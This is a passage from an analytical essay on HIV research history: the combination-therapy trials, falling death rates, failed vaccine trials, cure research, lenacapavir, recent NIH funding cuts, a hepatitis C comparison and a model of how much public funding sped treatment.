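*Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* raises the possibility that combinations help mainly by shrinking the virus population. If three drugs cut new infections from 100 million a day to 10,000, even a virus with one specific mutation would arise only once in ten days. The two explanations are compatible, and both favour starting several strong drugs together. But the arithmetic explains why one drug failed better than it predicts how often three would succeed, so trials were needed to find that out.

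### Three trials

After resistance to indinavir appeared, Merck began raising the dose and combining the drug with older ones. One early patient's virus had stayed suppressed, and Emini recalls in *Treating and Controlling HIV* that he concluded a strong enough regimen should suppress the virus in everyone. Combining drugs was an odd commercial decision because it meant Merck's expensive new drug might work only alongside a competitor's products.

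Merck's study 035 tested a triple therapy that included AZT and lamivudine. Abbott's study 247 and the ACTG's trial 320 were much larger and measured illness and deaths.

| | Study 035 | Study 247 | ACTG 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 97, with CD4 counts of 50 to 400 | 1,090, with CD4 counts of 100 or less | 1,156, with CD4 counts of 200 or less |
| Earlier treatment | AZT for at least 6 months | Nucleoside analogues for at least 9 months | AZT for at least 3 months |
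| Groups | Indinavir; AZT and lamivudine; all three | Ritonavir or placebo, added to existing drugs | AZT (or stavudine) and lamivudine, with or without indinavir |
| Length | 24 weeks for the main result, up to 52 in all | Median 29 weeks | Median 38 weeks |
| Main result | Viral load below 500 copies in 43%, 0% and 90% | AIDS-defining illness or death in 22% against 38% on placebo | AIDS or death in 6% with indinavir against 11% without |
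| Deaths | Too few to compare | 16% against 23% after about a year | 1.4% against 3.1% |
| Paid for by | Merck | Abbott | NIAID |

Study 035 had only about 30 people in each group, but a difference of 90% against none was large enough to be clear in a trial that size. The next phase tested the arithmetic more directly. Merck offered all three drugs to everyone, so the groups then differed only in when they had started each one. Two years after the trial began, 78% of those who had started the three drugs together still had fewer than 500 copies, compared with 30 to 45% of those who had begun with one or two and added the rest later.

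Study 247 showed that ritonavir, a potent protease inhibitor, could prolong life even in people with almost no immune function left; half of the patients had CD4 counts of about 20 or less. Many of the patients' existing drugs had probably stopped working, so the study was not a trial of triple therapy as such. The difference in deaths after a year understates the benefit, because patients on placebo could switch to ritonavir once the blinded phase ended.

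ACTG 320 was the proper test of three drugs against two. The trial's monitors stopped it early, in February 1997, because the two-drug group was doing clearly worse. Only about 26 people died in the whole trial, so the evidence on deaths alone is weaker than the percentages suggest. But AIDS or death was half as common in the three-drug group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial also supported using viral load to judge treatments, since the combination that had suppressed the virus best in study 035 kept more people well.

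Companies paid for the first two trials to produce results. The publicly funded trial confirmed those results a year after triple therapy came into use in 1996. It mattered for guidelines and insurers, but it cannot have made the treatment available sooner.

### Vancouver, July 1996

The eleventh international AIDS conference opened in Vancouver on 7 July 1996, three years after the gloomy meeting in Berlin. Researchers had already presented most of the important data at a smaller scientific meeting in Washington that winter, but in Vancouver the results reached thousands of doctors, patients and journalists. Longer follow-up from study 035 suggested that viral suppression could last, and Ho described newly infected patients whose virus had become undetectable on combinations. People talked openly about eradicating the virus.

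That same week, an international panel advised doctors, in guidelines published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, to use viral load to decide when to start and change treatment. The FDA had approved the first viral load test a month earlier.

Some people at the time thought scientists were promising too much. No patient had taken triple therapy for more than about two years, and nobody knew how long suppression would last. In July 1995, Ho had urged doctors to treat the infection "early and hard", from the moment of a positive test. The turnover figures made that sound reasonable, but no trial had shown that early treatment helped people without symptoms live longer. American guidelines moved back towards later treatment in 2001 because of side effects. A large trial settled the question in favour of early treatment in 2015, by which time the drugs were much easier to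 take.

### The fall in deaths

American death certificates recorded 43,115 deaths from HIV in 1995, 31,130 in 1996 and 16,516 in 1997, a fall of 62% in two years.

Triple therapy cannot account for all of the fall in deaths. Deaths rose only 2% from 1994 to 1995. New infections had peaked about a decade earlier, so fewer people were reaching the late stage of the disease. Doctors had also become better at preventing the pneumonia that had killed many patients. Some of the fall in 1996 came before most people could have got a protease inhibitor. Pairs of nucleoside analogues, which Delta and ACTG 175 had just shown to be better than AZT alone, probably helped that year.

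The HIV Outpatient Study, funded by the Centers for Disease Control, gives a better idea of what the drugs did. It followed 1,255 patients at American clinics who had all had a CD4 count below 100 at some point. Their death rate fell from 29.4 per 100 person-years in early 1995 to 8.8 in the second quarter of 1997, and a shrinking number of advanced cases could not explain the fall, since the study included only patients who had reached that stage. Patients on one drug did better than patients on none, those on combinations did better still, and those whose combination included a protease inhibitor did best.

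Doctors may have given the new drugs to patients who were already likely to do well, which would make the drugs look more effective than they were. For instance, patients with private insurance received protease inhibitors more often than those on public insurance, and also died less often.

The Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, the NIH-funded project that had supplied Mellors's data, avoids much of this problem by comparing periods instead of individual patients. It had approximate infection dates for 536 men, so it could compare men who had been infected for the same length of time in different years. Between 1993 and 1995, when many took two drugs, the men developed AIDS at about the same rate as in 1990 to 1993. Between mid-1995 and mid-1997 the rate was 65% lower. The death rate fell by an estimated 38%, though with a wide margin of error. Better general care should have produced a gradual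 improvement across all these years, but the change came abruptly when potent combinations arrived.

Together, the randomised trials and the cohorts leave little doubt that combination treatment caused most of the fall in deaths by 1997. The cohorts provide weaker evidence of how much was due to protease inhibitors and how much to better use of the older drugs, particularly in 1996.

### Side effects and missed doses

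The first combinations were hard to live with. In study 247, about a fifth of the patients on ritonavir stopped taking it, mostly because of early side effects, compared with 8% of those on placebo. The diver Greg Louganis dropped out of an Abbott trial although his viral load was falling, because the drug exhausted him and kept sending him to the bathroom. The writer Andrew Sullivan took 23 pills a day at three set times. Indinavir could cause kidney stones, and after a year or two many patients on combinations developed high cholesterol or lost fat from their faces and limbs.

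Difficult regimens lead to missed doses, which let the virus multiply and develop resistance while only some of the drugs remain in the blood. Some doctors withheld protease inhibitors from patients they thought too unreliable to take them, which spared those patients resistance but left them without effective treatment. The risk of resistance continued after treatment had succeeded. Among 2,692 people in British Columbia who started triple therapy between 1996 and 2005, Feder and colleagues found that the risk of new resistance was highest in the first year and then declined, but was still above zero after more than five years.

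### The wait in poorer countries

A protease inhibitor cost between $5,000 and $8,000 a year in the United States, not counting the other two drugs. Few people in Africa, where most people with HIV lived, could afford anything close to that. Prices fell sharply only after 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a generic three-drug combination for about $350 a year, and international programmes began to buy drugs on a large scale over the next few years.

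AIDS deaths worldwide peaked at 2.1 million in 2004, eight years after the Vancouver conference, according to *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) by UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme. Even in 2010, only 7.6 million people were receiving treatment.

By the end of 2025, 32.1 million of the 41 million people living with HIV (78%) were on treatment, leaving about 9 million untreated. Treatment was suppressing the virus in 74% of everyone with HIV. Only 55% of children with HIV were on treatment, a lower share than among adults. About 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses during the year (plausible range 430,000 to 780,000), 73% fewer than in 2004. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, from $8.8 billion to $7.3 billion, and UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) warns that the cuts are likely to cause a resurgence of the epidemic.

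## What the same effort did not produce

NIH has funded HIV vaccine research for about forty years, and there is still no vaccine. Doctors have cured only a handful of people of HIV, all of whom needed a risky transplant for cancer. The scientists seeking a vaccine or a cure worked on the same virus as those who developed the drugs, with the same urgency and many of the same funders. Their results therefore help to show what funding could achieve when the problem was not tractable, though the vaccine programme was also much smaller than the drug programme until the late 1990s.

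### The forecast of 1984

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and could now grow the virus in bulk. In the full statement, which the department official McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper from the same day, was firmer, saying that a vaccine should be ready for clinical testing within that time. The science journalist Judith Randal doubted this forecast in a column for MIT Technology Review.

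The prediction was about testing, though people often remember it as the promise of a finished vaccine. It was off by only about a year, since NIH began the first American trial of a candidate in 1987. The mistake was to assume that a vaccine would follow quickly once scientists could grow the virus. That assumption had held for polio and measles, where researchers killed or weakened the virus and injected it. Few were willing to do this with a virus that inserts itself permanently into human DNA, so most early candidates contained only one of HIV's proteins. The first trial large enough to show whether a vaccine prevented infection did not begin until 1998. Performance records published by the White House list a later federal target of developing a vaccine by 2010.

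### How much NIH spent on vaccines

Vaccine research was a small part of the surge. According to NIAID, NIH spent about $194 million on it in FY1999, double the FY1995 figure. That implies a little under $100 million in FY1995, about 7% of NIH's AIDS budget and well under half of what it spent on clinical trials.

After the 1996 Levine report called for more emphasis on vaccines, the budget grew quickly. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIH's *FY 2008 Congressional Budget Justification* and the AIDS budget that NIH presented for FY2016.

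| Fiscal year | Vaccines | Treatment research |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 452 | 728 |
| 2005 | 509 | 732 |
| 2006 | 581 | 635 |
| 2012 | 557 | 707 |
| 2013 | 518 | 701 |
| 2014 | 533 | 736 |
| 2015 | 537 | 746 |

At around $550 million a year, NIH would have spent roughly $10 billion on HIV vaccines between FY2005 and FY2022. In cash terms, that is close to what the whole federal government spent on all AIDS research from 1982 to 1995, though because of inflation the vaccine money bought perhaps half as much.

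Other funders also contributed for a time. According to *The HIV Vaccine Funding Landscape in 2010* (2011), by the non-profit vaccine developer IAVI, worldwide funding for HIV vaccine research rose from $327 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2007, then fell by about 10% after a large trial failed. By 2022 NIH was providing 81% of the world total, according to Abboud's *HIV vaccine research funding faces an uncertain future* (2025). Companies, by contrast, paid for most of the development of protease inhibitors.

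More money did not fix everything reviewers had criticised. In 2000 the Treatment Action Group found that NIH's vaccine programme had grown substantially, but that the group's own recommendations still resembled many of those in the Levine report.

### Why a vaccine is harder than a drug

Most vaccines imitate an infection that people can survive. Someone who recovers from measles is protected for life, so vaccine developers know that a protective immune response exists and roughly what it looks like. But almost nobody clears HIV. Fewer than 1% of infected people control the virus without drugs, and most of them still carry it. A vaccine also has very little time to work, because the virus inserts its DNA into long-lived cells within days of infection.

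HIV also evolves faster than any other known virus, according to Michigan Public (2025), and splits into many variants even within one person. An antibody has to fit the part of the virus it attaches to, but the parts that are easiest to reach change the most. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) compares these parts to decoys because antibodies against them work on few other strains.

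Some parts of HIV's surface protein can't change much, such as the spot that attaches to CD4. But that spot lies in a recess, and a dense coat of sugars covers most of the protein around it. Human cells make those sugars, so the immune system mostly treats them as the body's own.

A minority of infected people eventually make "broadly neutralizing" antibodies, which reach these stable parts and block many strains. This usually takes years, and by then their own virus has mutated to escape. Such antibodies can still prevent infection if they are present beforehand. Two trials published in 2021 gave 4,623 people infusions of one of them, VRC01, or a placebo. VRC01 did not significantly reduce infections overall, but it cut infections with the most susceptible strains, about a third of those in circulation, by about 75%.

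A protease inhibitor avoids most of these difficulties. It blocks a part of an enzyme that the virus cannot alter without weakening itself somewhat, and chemists could design it without relying on an immune response.

### Eight large trials

Between 2003 and 2023, researchers reported eight large trials of whether a vaccine prevented HIV infection. More than 40,000 people took part.

| Trial | Reported | Participants | Infections, vaccine against placebo |
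|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | 2003 | 5,403, mostly gay men in North America | 6.7% against 7.0% |
| VAX003 | 2003 | 2,546 people in Bangkok who injected drugs | 106 against 105 |
| STEP | 2007 | 3,000, mainly in the Americas | 49 against 33 (men) |
| RV144 | 2009 | 16,402 Thai adults | 51 against 74 |
| HVTN 505 | 2013 | 2,504 men and transgender women in the United States | 27 against 21 |
| HVTN 702 | 2020 | 5,404 South African adults | 138 against 133 |
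| Imbokodo | 2021 | About 2,600 women in southern Africa | 51 against 63 |
| Mosaico | 2023 | About 3,900 men and transgender people in Europe and the Americas | No benefit; stopped early |

The two trials of 2003 tested vaccines made from gp120, the outer part of HIV's surface protein. NIAID had declined in 1994 to fund large trials of such vaccines because the early evidence looked weak, so a small company, VaxGen, ran the trials largely on investors' money. The vaccines produced antibodies that blocked laboratory strains of HIV but did not protect people from the strains in circulation.

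Merck's vaccine in the STEP trial took another approach, using a common cold virus to carry three HIV genes into the body in the hope of producing immune cells that would kill infected cells. Monitors stopped the trial in September 2007. Vaccinated men had become infected more often than men on placebo, especially if they were uncircumcised or already had antibodies to the cold virus.

RV144 is the only one of the eight that showed a statistically significant benefit. It combined one of the failed gp120 vaccines with a bird virus carrying HIV genes, and infections were 31% lower in the vaccinated group. NIH called this a "modest success", which may have been generous. If the vaccine did nothing, a difference this large would still turn up about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). A standard formula gives the least doubt that a reader should keep after such a result:

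odds that the vaccine does nothing ≥ earlier odds × (−e × p × ln p)

With p = 0.04, the multiplier is 0.35. Someone who had given the vaccine an even chance of working should still have put the chance that it did nothing at 26% at least. Someone who had given it a one-in-five chance should still have thought that it probably did nothing. Many scientists had been at least that sceptical before the trial.

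HVTN 702 tested a version of the same combination adapted to the strain common in South Africa, and it made no difference. The Thai result may have been luck, the changes may have weakened the vaccine, or a modest effect may have disappeared among people who were exposed to HIV far more often. Imbokodo and Mosaico used a cold virus carrying "mosaic" proteins, assembled by computer from many strains. Imbokodo's 25% reduction could easily have been due to chance, and Mosaico's monitors stopped that trial in January 2023 because it had no prospect of success.

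Each of these vaccine trials took about three years or more to answer one question. David Ho and colleagues needed 20 patients and two weeks to see that ritonavir suppressed the virus. Vaccine researchers had no equivalent of viral load, because nobody knew which laboratory measure would predict protection. Drug developers could therefore correct their mistakes many times in the time it took to test one vaccine.

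### Building an antibody in steps

After these failures, the field turned to small, early trials, according to *State of the Field* (2025) by AVAC, a group that campaigns for HIV prevention research. Much of the work now tries to induce broadly neutralizing antibodies through a method called germline targeting. Very few of a person's B cells, the cells that make antibodies, could ever develop the ability to make this kind. The first injection is an engineered protein that attaches to those rare cells and makes them multiply. A series of different boosters is then supposed to favour the descendants whose mutations bring them closer to making the finished antibody.

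The first steps work. In two trials published in May 2025, G002 in North America and G003 in Africa, the first vaccine activated the right cells in nearly everyone who received the planned doses. All 17 people in G002 who also received a different booster made antibodies of the intended class, and in most of them the antibodies had several of the useful mutations. A third trial had a similar early result with another protein. But nobody has yet given volunteers the whole sequence and produced antibodies that block many strains. Some people in G002 also developed hives. Dennis Burton of Scripps Research, a leader of this work, told Abboud that the next four or five years would be critical.

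The research has already helped with other diseases. Burton credits it with much of the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines, and Abboud says it also led to vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious lung infections. Burton was defending a threatened grant, but the connection is real, because some of the same scientists learned while working on HIV how to hold a viral surface protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise.

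### Why triple therapy did not eradicate HIV

In 1996, the hope of eradicating HIV rested on the same kind of mathematics used to explain drug resistance. On triple therapy, viral load first falls steeply, then more slowly as longer-lived infected cells die off. In May 1997, Perelson, Ho and colleagues calculated that perfectly effective treatment would eliminate these cells in 2.3 to 3.1 years. They warned that the virus might also survive somewhere they had not measured.

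In 1997 three groups, led by Robert Siliciano of Johns Hopkins University, Douglas Richman and Anthony Fauci, grew HIV from the resting CD4 cells of patients whose viral load had long been undetectable. Some CD4 cells survive infection and go into a resting state as memory cells, which normally preserve immunity for decades. The viral DNA inside them is inactive, so the cells make no viral proteins for the immune system to recognise and no viral enzymes for the drugs to block. When such a cell becomes active again, it can start producing virus. These infected resting cells are called the latent reservoir, and they are the reason the virus usually returns within weeks when a patient stops treatment.

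Siliciano's group later estimated the reservoir's half-life at about 44 months. At that rate, a patient with a million cells in the reservoir would need about 20 halvings, or 73 years, to get down to the last one. It may take even longer, because infected cells also divide and copy the viral DNA along with their own.

After a stem cell transplant, at least seven people had no detectable HIV capable of multiplying. The first was Timothy Ray Brown, an American with leukaemia who had the transplant in Berlin in 2007. His donor had two defective copies of the gene for CCR5, the protein that most HIV strains need to enter a cell. More recent patients in Geneva and Berlin stayed free of the virus although their donors had at least one working copy, which suggests that the donor's immune cells can also destroy the reservoir of dormant virus. The transplant kills too many patients to justify using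 it on anyone who does not need it for cancer. Drugs that reactivate the dormant virus to kill infected cells have not yet meaningfully shrunk the reservoir.

Cure research received substantial funding only after Brown's case. Global spending on it rose from $88.1 million in 2012 to $323.9 million in 2018, according to an AVAC newsletter. NIH spent $127.3 million in FY2015, about 4% of its AIDS budget, and planned to spend $149.1 million the next year. The lack of a general cure is therefore weaker evidence of what large sums can achieve than the lack of a vaccine.

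### A drug that does part of a vaccine's job

Treatment research has come closer to providing the protection a vaccine was meant to give. Since 2012, Americans without HIV have been able to take daily pills to avoid infection. Lenacapavir, from Gilead Sciences, is injected only twice a year. It disrupts the capsid, the protein shell around the virus's genes.

In a trial among 5,338 young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received lenacapavir became infected with HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who were given a standard daily pill. A second trial, mostly among gay men, recorded 2 infections among 2,179 people on lenacapavir and 9 among 1,086 on the pill. The FDA approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. Gilead's US price was about $28,000 a year, but other manufacturers have agreed to sell copies in poorer countries for about $40, and the first copies reached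 Zambia in November 2026 (Brunet 2026, *Global Health Watch*).

Lenacapavir depended on decades of publicly funded work on the capsid, including Wes Sundquist's at the University of Utah. Think Global Health points out that it is not as good as a vaccine would be. People have to return for a dose every six months, the virus can occasionally become resistant, and only those who think they are at risk will ask for it, whereas a vaccine could be given to whole populations.

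It also makes vaccines harder to test. Suppose a trial needs 100 infections for a clear answer. If participants became infected at 2.4% a year, roughly the background rate in the lenacapavir trials, researchers would have to follow about 4,200 people for a year. If everyone took lenacapavir and became infected at 0.1% a year, the rate in the second trial, researchers would have to follow 100,000.

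### American vaccine funding in 2025 and 2026

The US government has used the success of prevention drugs as a reason to spend less on vaccines. On 30 May 2025, NIH officials told the two main research consortia, at Duke University and Scripps, that the agency would not renew their grants. They said the health department had chosen "to go with currently available approaches", according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Is Ending Multiple HIV Vaccine Studies, Scientists and Officials Say*. Trials of Moderna's vaccines in NIH's network also stopped. AVAC puts the consortia's funding at about $67 million a year, a tenth of the world total, though the original awards of $129 million each over seven years average about $37 million a year combined.

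Burton thought the decision would probably set the field back a decade, because the teams would break up and be hard to reassemble. Burton's own programme was losing the money, but NIH's experience in the 1980s supports the general point that a research workforce takes years to build.

More uncertainty followed in 2026, when the President's FY2027 request proposed cutting NIAID by 28%. NIH's accompanying explanation did not mention HIV vaccine research. *New US HIV research plan* (Collins, 2026) describes an October NIH plan that prioritized better use of existing tools over basic and clinical science. That month NIH also told its four HIV trial networks, one of which tests vaccines, to pause new studies they could not finish by 30 November 2027. The networks cost more than $300 million a year, according to Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits ‘pause’*.

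Congress has resisted. aidsmap's *The war on science* reports that the veteran activist Peter Staley noted early in 2026 that NIH and NIAID had received more money after objections from both parties. Hull (2026), in *Global Health Watch*, saw further resistance in that November's funding bills. Treatment Action Group's *TAG Scores a Big Win in Our Fight to Save AIDS Research* (2026) announced that NIAID had finally invited applications for the networks' next seven years on 20 November. The group had campaigned for the invitation, which does not specify how much the vaccine network will get.

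Private money is keeping some of the work going. The Gates Foundation is the main funder of G004, a germline-targeting trial in Africa that began in January 2026, according to IAVI's *HIV Vaccine Awareness Day 2026* (2026). Another African trial, BRILLIANT 011, lost much of its funding and now has one arm in South Africa instead of sites in several countries.

### Money or difficulty

In 1996 there were effective AIDS drugs but no vaccine. That difference alone is weak evidence that a vaccine was harder to develop, because NIH had been spending about 7% of its AIDS money on vaccines, and companies had put far more into drugs than into vaccines. Someone in 1996 could reasonably have concluded that vaccine research just needed a bigger budget.

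A shortage of public money can't explain why vaccine research lagged so far behind treatment research over the following decades. From FY2004, NIH's vaccine budget was between 62% and 91% as large as its treatment research budget in every year listed above. Treatment research kept producing better drugs, while vaccine research had only one positive result, which was doubtful.

Besides the difficulty of the science, differences in starting material and market could help explain why there were drugs but no vaccine. Drug developers inherited AZT from cancer research and hundreds of protease inhibitors from work on blood pressure, and they could expect rich customers. Vaccine developers had no such stock of candidates, and most of the people who needed a vaccine were poor. Companies stayed away from vaccines partly because the science looked unpromising, so the difficulty contributed to the lack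 of private investment.

The failure to develop a vaccine shows that a large budget, an urgent need and able scientists were not enough on their own. The money may still have helped treatment, where researchers had a known target and a quick way to measure progress. Officials could not easily have told in advance which goal would be easier, and in 1984 Heckler had given a date for a vaccine but not for a drug.

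## How much sooner the surge brought effective treatment

The surge in AIDS research funding probably brought combination therapy forward by about a year, though anything from zero to three years is plausible. That estimate is relative to a scenario in which the government spent half as much on AIDS research every year from 1982. The evidence is indirect and includes the order in which scientists made their discoveries, the slower search for hepatitis C drugs, economists' studies of NIH grants and a simple model of research spending.

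### Which steps depended on the surge

The surge could bring treatment sooner only by shortening the slowest chain of steps. The last column of the table gives a judgement about whether the surge sped up each step, based on who did the work and when.

| Step | Date | Who mainly did it | Did the surge help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to detect retroviruses and grow human immune cells | 1970–1980 | Cancer researchers | No |
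| Isolating HIV | 1983–84 | French and American retrovirus laboratories | No |
| Reading HIV's genes | 1985 | Several laboratories, public and private | No |
| Finding AZT and didanosine | 1985–86 | Burroughs Wellcome and the National Cancer Institute | No |
| Showing that HIV needs its protease | 1986–88 | Roche and Merck, after work at the National Cancer Institute | Partly |
| Solving the protease's structure | 1989 | Merck and the National Cancer Institute | Partly |
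| Discovering drug resistance | 1989 | Wellcome, with samples from American patients | Partly |
| Making protease inhibitors that work by mouth | 1986–93 | Roche, Merck and Abbott | Partly, for ritonavir |
| Measuring how fast the virus multiplies | 1994–95 | Researchers with NIH, Army, company and charity money | Yes |
| Testing the drugs in patients | 1990–96 | Companies and the ACTG | Partly |

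The first four steps were complete or nearly complete before the large budgets began, and they drew most heavily on cancer research. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered reverse transcriptase while studying viruses that cause tumours in animals. Laboratories could then detect a retrovirus in a culture by testing for the enzyme. During the 1970s Robert Gallo's group at the National Cancer Institute learned to keep human T cells, which include CD4 cells, growing outside the body, and in 1980 it reported the first retrovirus found in people. The French group that isolated HIV in 1983 used both methods.

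If AIDS had appeared in 1965, even an enormous research budget could hardly have produced a drug within ten years, because nobody knew then how retroviruses copied their genes. Cancer researchers worked that out before AIDS appeared, so their work probably saved more time than the surge did.

From 1986, the slowest part of developing effective treatment was making and testing a strong protease inhibitor that patients could swallow. Merck did this with indinavir without a known NIH grant for the drug, and the FDA approved it in March 1996. On that evidence alone, the surge in funding did not bring effective treatment any sooner.

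The surge may have brought effective treatment even sooner than that, because the viral turnover experiments, which NIH helped to pay for, persuaded Abbott and Merck to commit to large, fast trials in 1995. If the results had come a year later, the companies might have waited a year too. But Merck was already measuring viral load in its own patients and would probably have noticed how quickly it fell.

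The other reason is competition. Merck found indinavir with the help of Roche's published formula, and by 1995 it was racing Abbott. The former leader of Abbott's project testified that it might not have existed without an NIH grant. Merck might have moved more slowly with fewer rivals. Together, the experiments and the competition could have brought effective treatment a year or two sooner.

Listing the steps like this probably understates the effect of public money. NIH grants paid to train virologists whom companies later hired, and funded research that company scientists read. That help was spread across many steps, and nobody has measured how much time it saved.

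### The comparison with hepatitis C

Like HIV, the hepatitis C virus causes lifelong infection, and doctors eventually learned to treat it with combinations of drugs, including protease inhibitors. Hepatitis C research received far less public money, and effective treatment took almost twice as long to arrive. The dates for hepatitis C come mainly from Dietz and Maasoumy (2022), in *Direct-Acting Antiviral Agents for Hepatitis C Virus Infection*.

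| | HIV | Hepatitis C |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists identify the virus | 1983 | 1989 |
| Laboratories can test drugs against it in human cells | 1984 | 1999 (partial system), 2005 (whole virus) |
| First drug aimed at the virus itself | 1987 | 2011 |
| Effective combinations in general use | 1996 | 2014 |
| NIH spending, FY1992 to FY1999 | $11.1 billion on HIV | $1.3 billion on all liver disease |

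Effective treatment took 13 years for HIV and 25 for hepatitis C. If money explained the whole difference, HIV's larger budget would have brought treatment 12 years sooner. NIH spent almost nine times as much on HIV as on all liver disease in the 1990s, and hepatitis C received only part of the liver money. The size of that part is uncertain because NIH had no consistent way of reporting it across its institutes, as Guterman (2009) found for the Treatment Action Group. In 1999, NIDDK, the NIH institute responsible for liver disease, announced $28 million for an eight-year hepatitis C trial (NIDDK, 1999), whereas NIH was spending about $250 million a year on AIDS trials in the mid-1990s.

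But hepatitis C researchers, unlike HIV researchers, could not grow the virus in the laboratory, so they had no good way to tell whether a compound stopped it. *Hepatitis C virus replicons* says that this slowed drug development "very much", and *Permissiveness of human hepatoma cell lines for HCV infection* calls it the main obstacle since 1989. Ralf Bartenschlager's group in Germany got round part of the problem in 1999 with replicons, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside liver cells. Researchers could not reliably grow the whole virus until 2005.

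Most of the twelve-year difference between HIV and hepatitis C disappears if we count from when laboratories could test drugs. Effective treatment then took 12 years for HIV. For hepatitis C it took 15 years from the first replicons, or 9 from the first laboratory system that used the whole virus. A larger budget might have produced a laboratory system sooner, but *The Inaugural Australian Centre for Hepatitis Virology Public Panel Discussion* describes thousands of scientists working on laboratory systems and drugs, so the problem was hardly neglected.

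Hepatitis C was also less urgent. After 20 years of chronic infection, only about 16% of people have cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver. Doctors already had a partial treatment in interferon, an immune protein with harsh side effects, which remained standard until 2014, according to *Reporter Replicons for Antiviral Drug Discovery against Positive Single-Stranded RNA Viruses*. Bad luck also caused delays. An early protease inhibitor, BILN-2061, sharply reduced the virus in patients, but its developers abandoned it because it appeared to damage animals' hearts.

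The two histories are also connected. Scientists used enzymes from retroviruses to identify hepatitis C and copy its genes, and by the time they could test drugs against it, they already knew from HIV that blocking a viral protease could work. Without AIDS research, hepatitis C treatment might have taken even longer. Based on this comparison, the surge may have brought effective HIV treatment several years sooner or no sooner at all, but it is very unlikely to have brought it twelve years sooner.

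### What economists have found about NIH money

Diseases that receive more research money may simply be the ones where science is already moving fast. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using NIH's score cutoff for grants. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are of similar quality, so a research area that happens to have more of them above it gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

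The economists linked grants made between 1980 and 2005 to patents granted up to 2012. An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents held by private companies, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The figure covers all patents in the area, whether or not they cite NIH-funded work, so it is evidence that public money did not merely replace research that companies would have paid for themselves.

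The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to more than five patents. It also changed as the analysis developed. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of an early version, gave 3.1.

Half of $10.5 billion is about $5.3 billion, so at 2.7 patents per $10 million, halving AIDS research would have meant about 1,400 fewer company patents. Adjusting for inflation would raise the number. But fewer than 1% of the company patents in the study covered an approved drug, so only about a dozen of the 1,400 would have covered one, and one drug can have several patents. Azoulay and colleagues also found that half of the patents resulting from NIH money were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted. The calculation suggests that the surge contributed to a few HIV drugs, but it does not show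 which ones or when.

Timing is the larger problem. Within ten years, only about 20% of NIH grants made between 1980 and 1985 had produced research cited by a patent, and a patented compound still needs years of testing. NIAID grants did better than most, and more than 60% were cited by a patent after about 15 years. Even so, most of the benefit of grants made in 1988 would have come after 1996. The study also leaves out contracts, which made up 29% of NIH's AIDS spending in 1988, and grants reviewed by temporary panels.

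Another study, published in *Science* in 2025, more directly addresses what a much smaller budget would have meant. As its co-author Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, the economists used reviewers' scores to identify the NIH grants that would have gone unfunded between 1980 and 2007 if the agency's budget had been 40% smaller. They then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved this century. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the results for 557 drugs.

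| Link to a grant that would have been cut | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges the grant | 14 | 3% |
| A patent cites at least one paper the grant paid for | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to such papers | 65 | 12% |

A citation does not prove that the drug depended on the research. A company may cite a paper for background, and other scientists might have made the same discovery a little later. The many contributions that citations miss include earlier discoveries behind the cited papers and the work of scientists who could not have trained on a smaller budget. The study therefore can't estimate how many drugs would have been lost with less funding, let alone how many years treatment would have been delayed.

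The sample begins with approvals in 2000, so it includes none of the 1996 drugs. It does include two later HIV drugs, Emtriva (approved in 2003) and Truvada (2004). Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut* reports that both are linked by citations to research that the cut would have removed. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that cuts made now would begin to affect new drugs in roughly 15 years. If the surge worked on the same schedule, the 1988 funding had its main effect on the simpler and safer drugs of the early 2000s, not on the first combinations.

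Some AIDS research could reach patients faster because NIH also ran trials and gave grants directly to drug companies. Abbott received its grant only seven and a half years before ritonavir was approved.

*The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding* reached a less favourable result for drugs already in human trials. A drug's chance of approval rose with private spending but had no statistically significant relationship with NIH funding. This is partly because companies spend most on drugs that are already doing well. But the result fits the history of indinavir, whose final stages of development depended on Merck's willingness to keep paying.

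### A model of the delay

A simple model can estimate how many years a smaller budget would have delayed treatment. It assumes that a year's progress equals that year's research spending raised to the power λ (lambda). Doubling spending then doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by 41% if λ is 0.5 and by 19% if λ is 0.25. A value below 1 is more realistic for AIDS, because the field was short of scientists and NIH was short of staff.

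Suppose also that effective treatment needed all the progress made between 1982 and 1995. With half the money, each year yields only 1/2^λ as much progress. The field therefore reaches the end of 1995 with some of the work missing, and has to make it up at half of the 1996 budget. The delay in years is

delay = (2^λ − 1) × Σ (sₜ ÷ s₁₉₉₆)^λ

where sₜ is research spending in year t and the sum runs from 1982 to 1995. When λ is 1 the calculation needs no formula. Using Steckel's figures, half the budget leaves $5,266 million of work undone by the end of 1995. At $827 million a year, half of the 1996 level, finishing it takes 6.4 years.

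Those delays would apply only if all the work had depended on public money, but companies did much of it, and some of the steps were complete before the surge. If each "partly" in the table of steps counts as half, about a third of the steps depended on the surge. The steps were not equally important, so the next table uses two shares, a quarter and a half.

| λ | Delay if public money controlled everything | If it controlled half | If it controlled a quarter |
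|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9 years | 1.0 | 0.5 |
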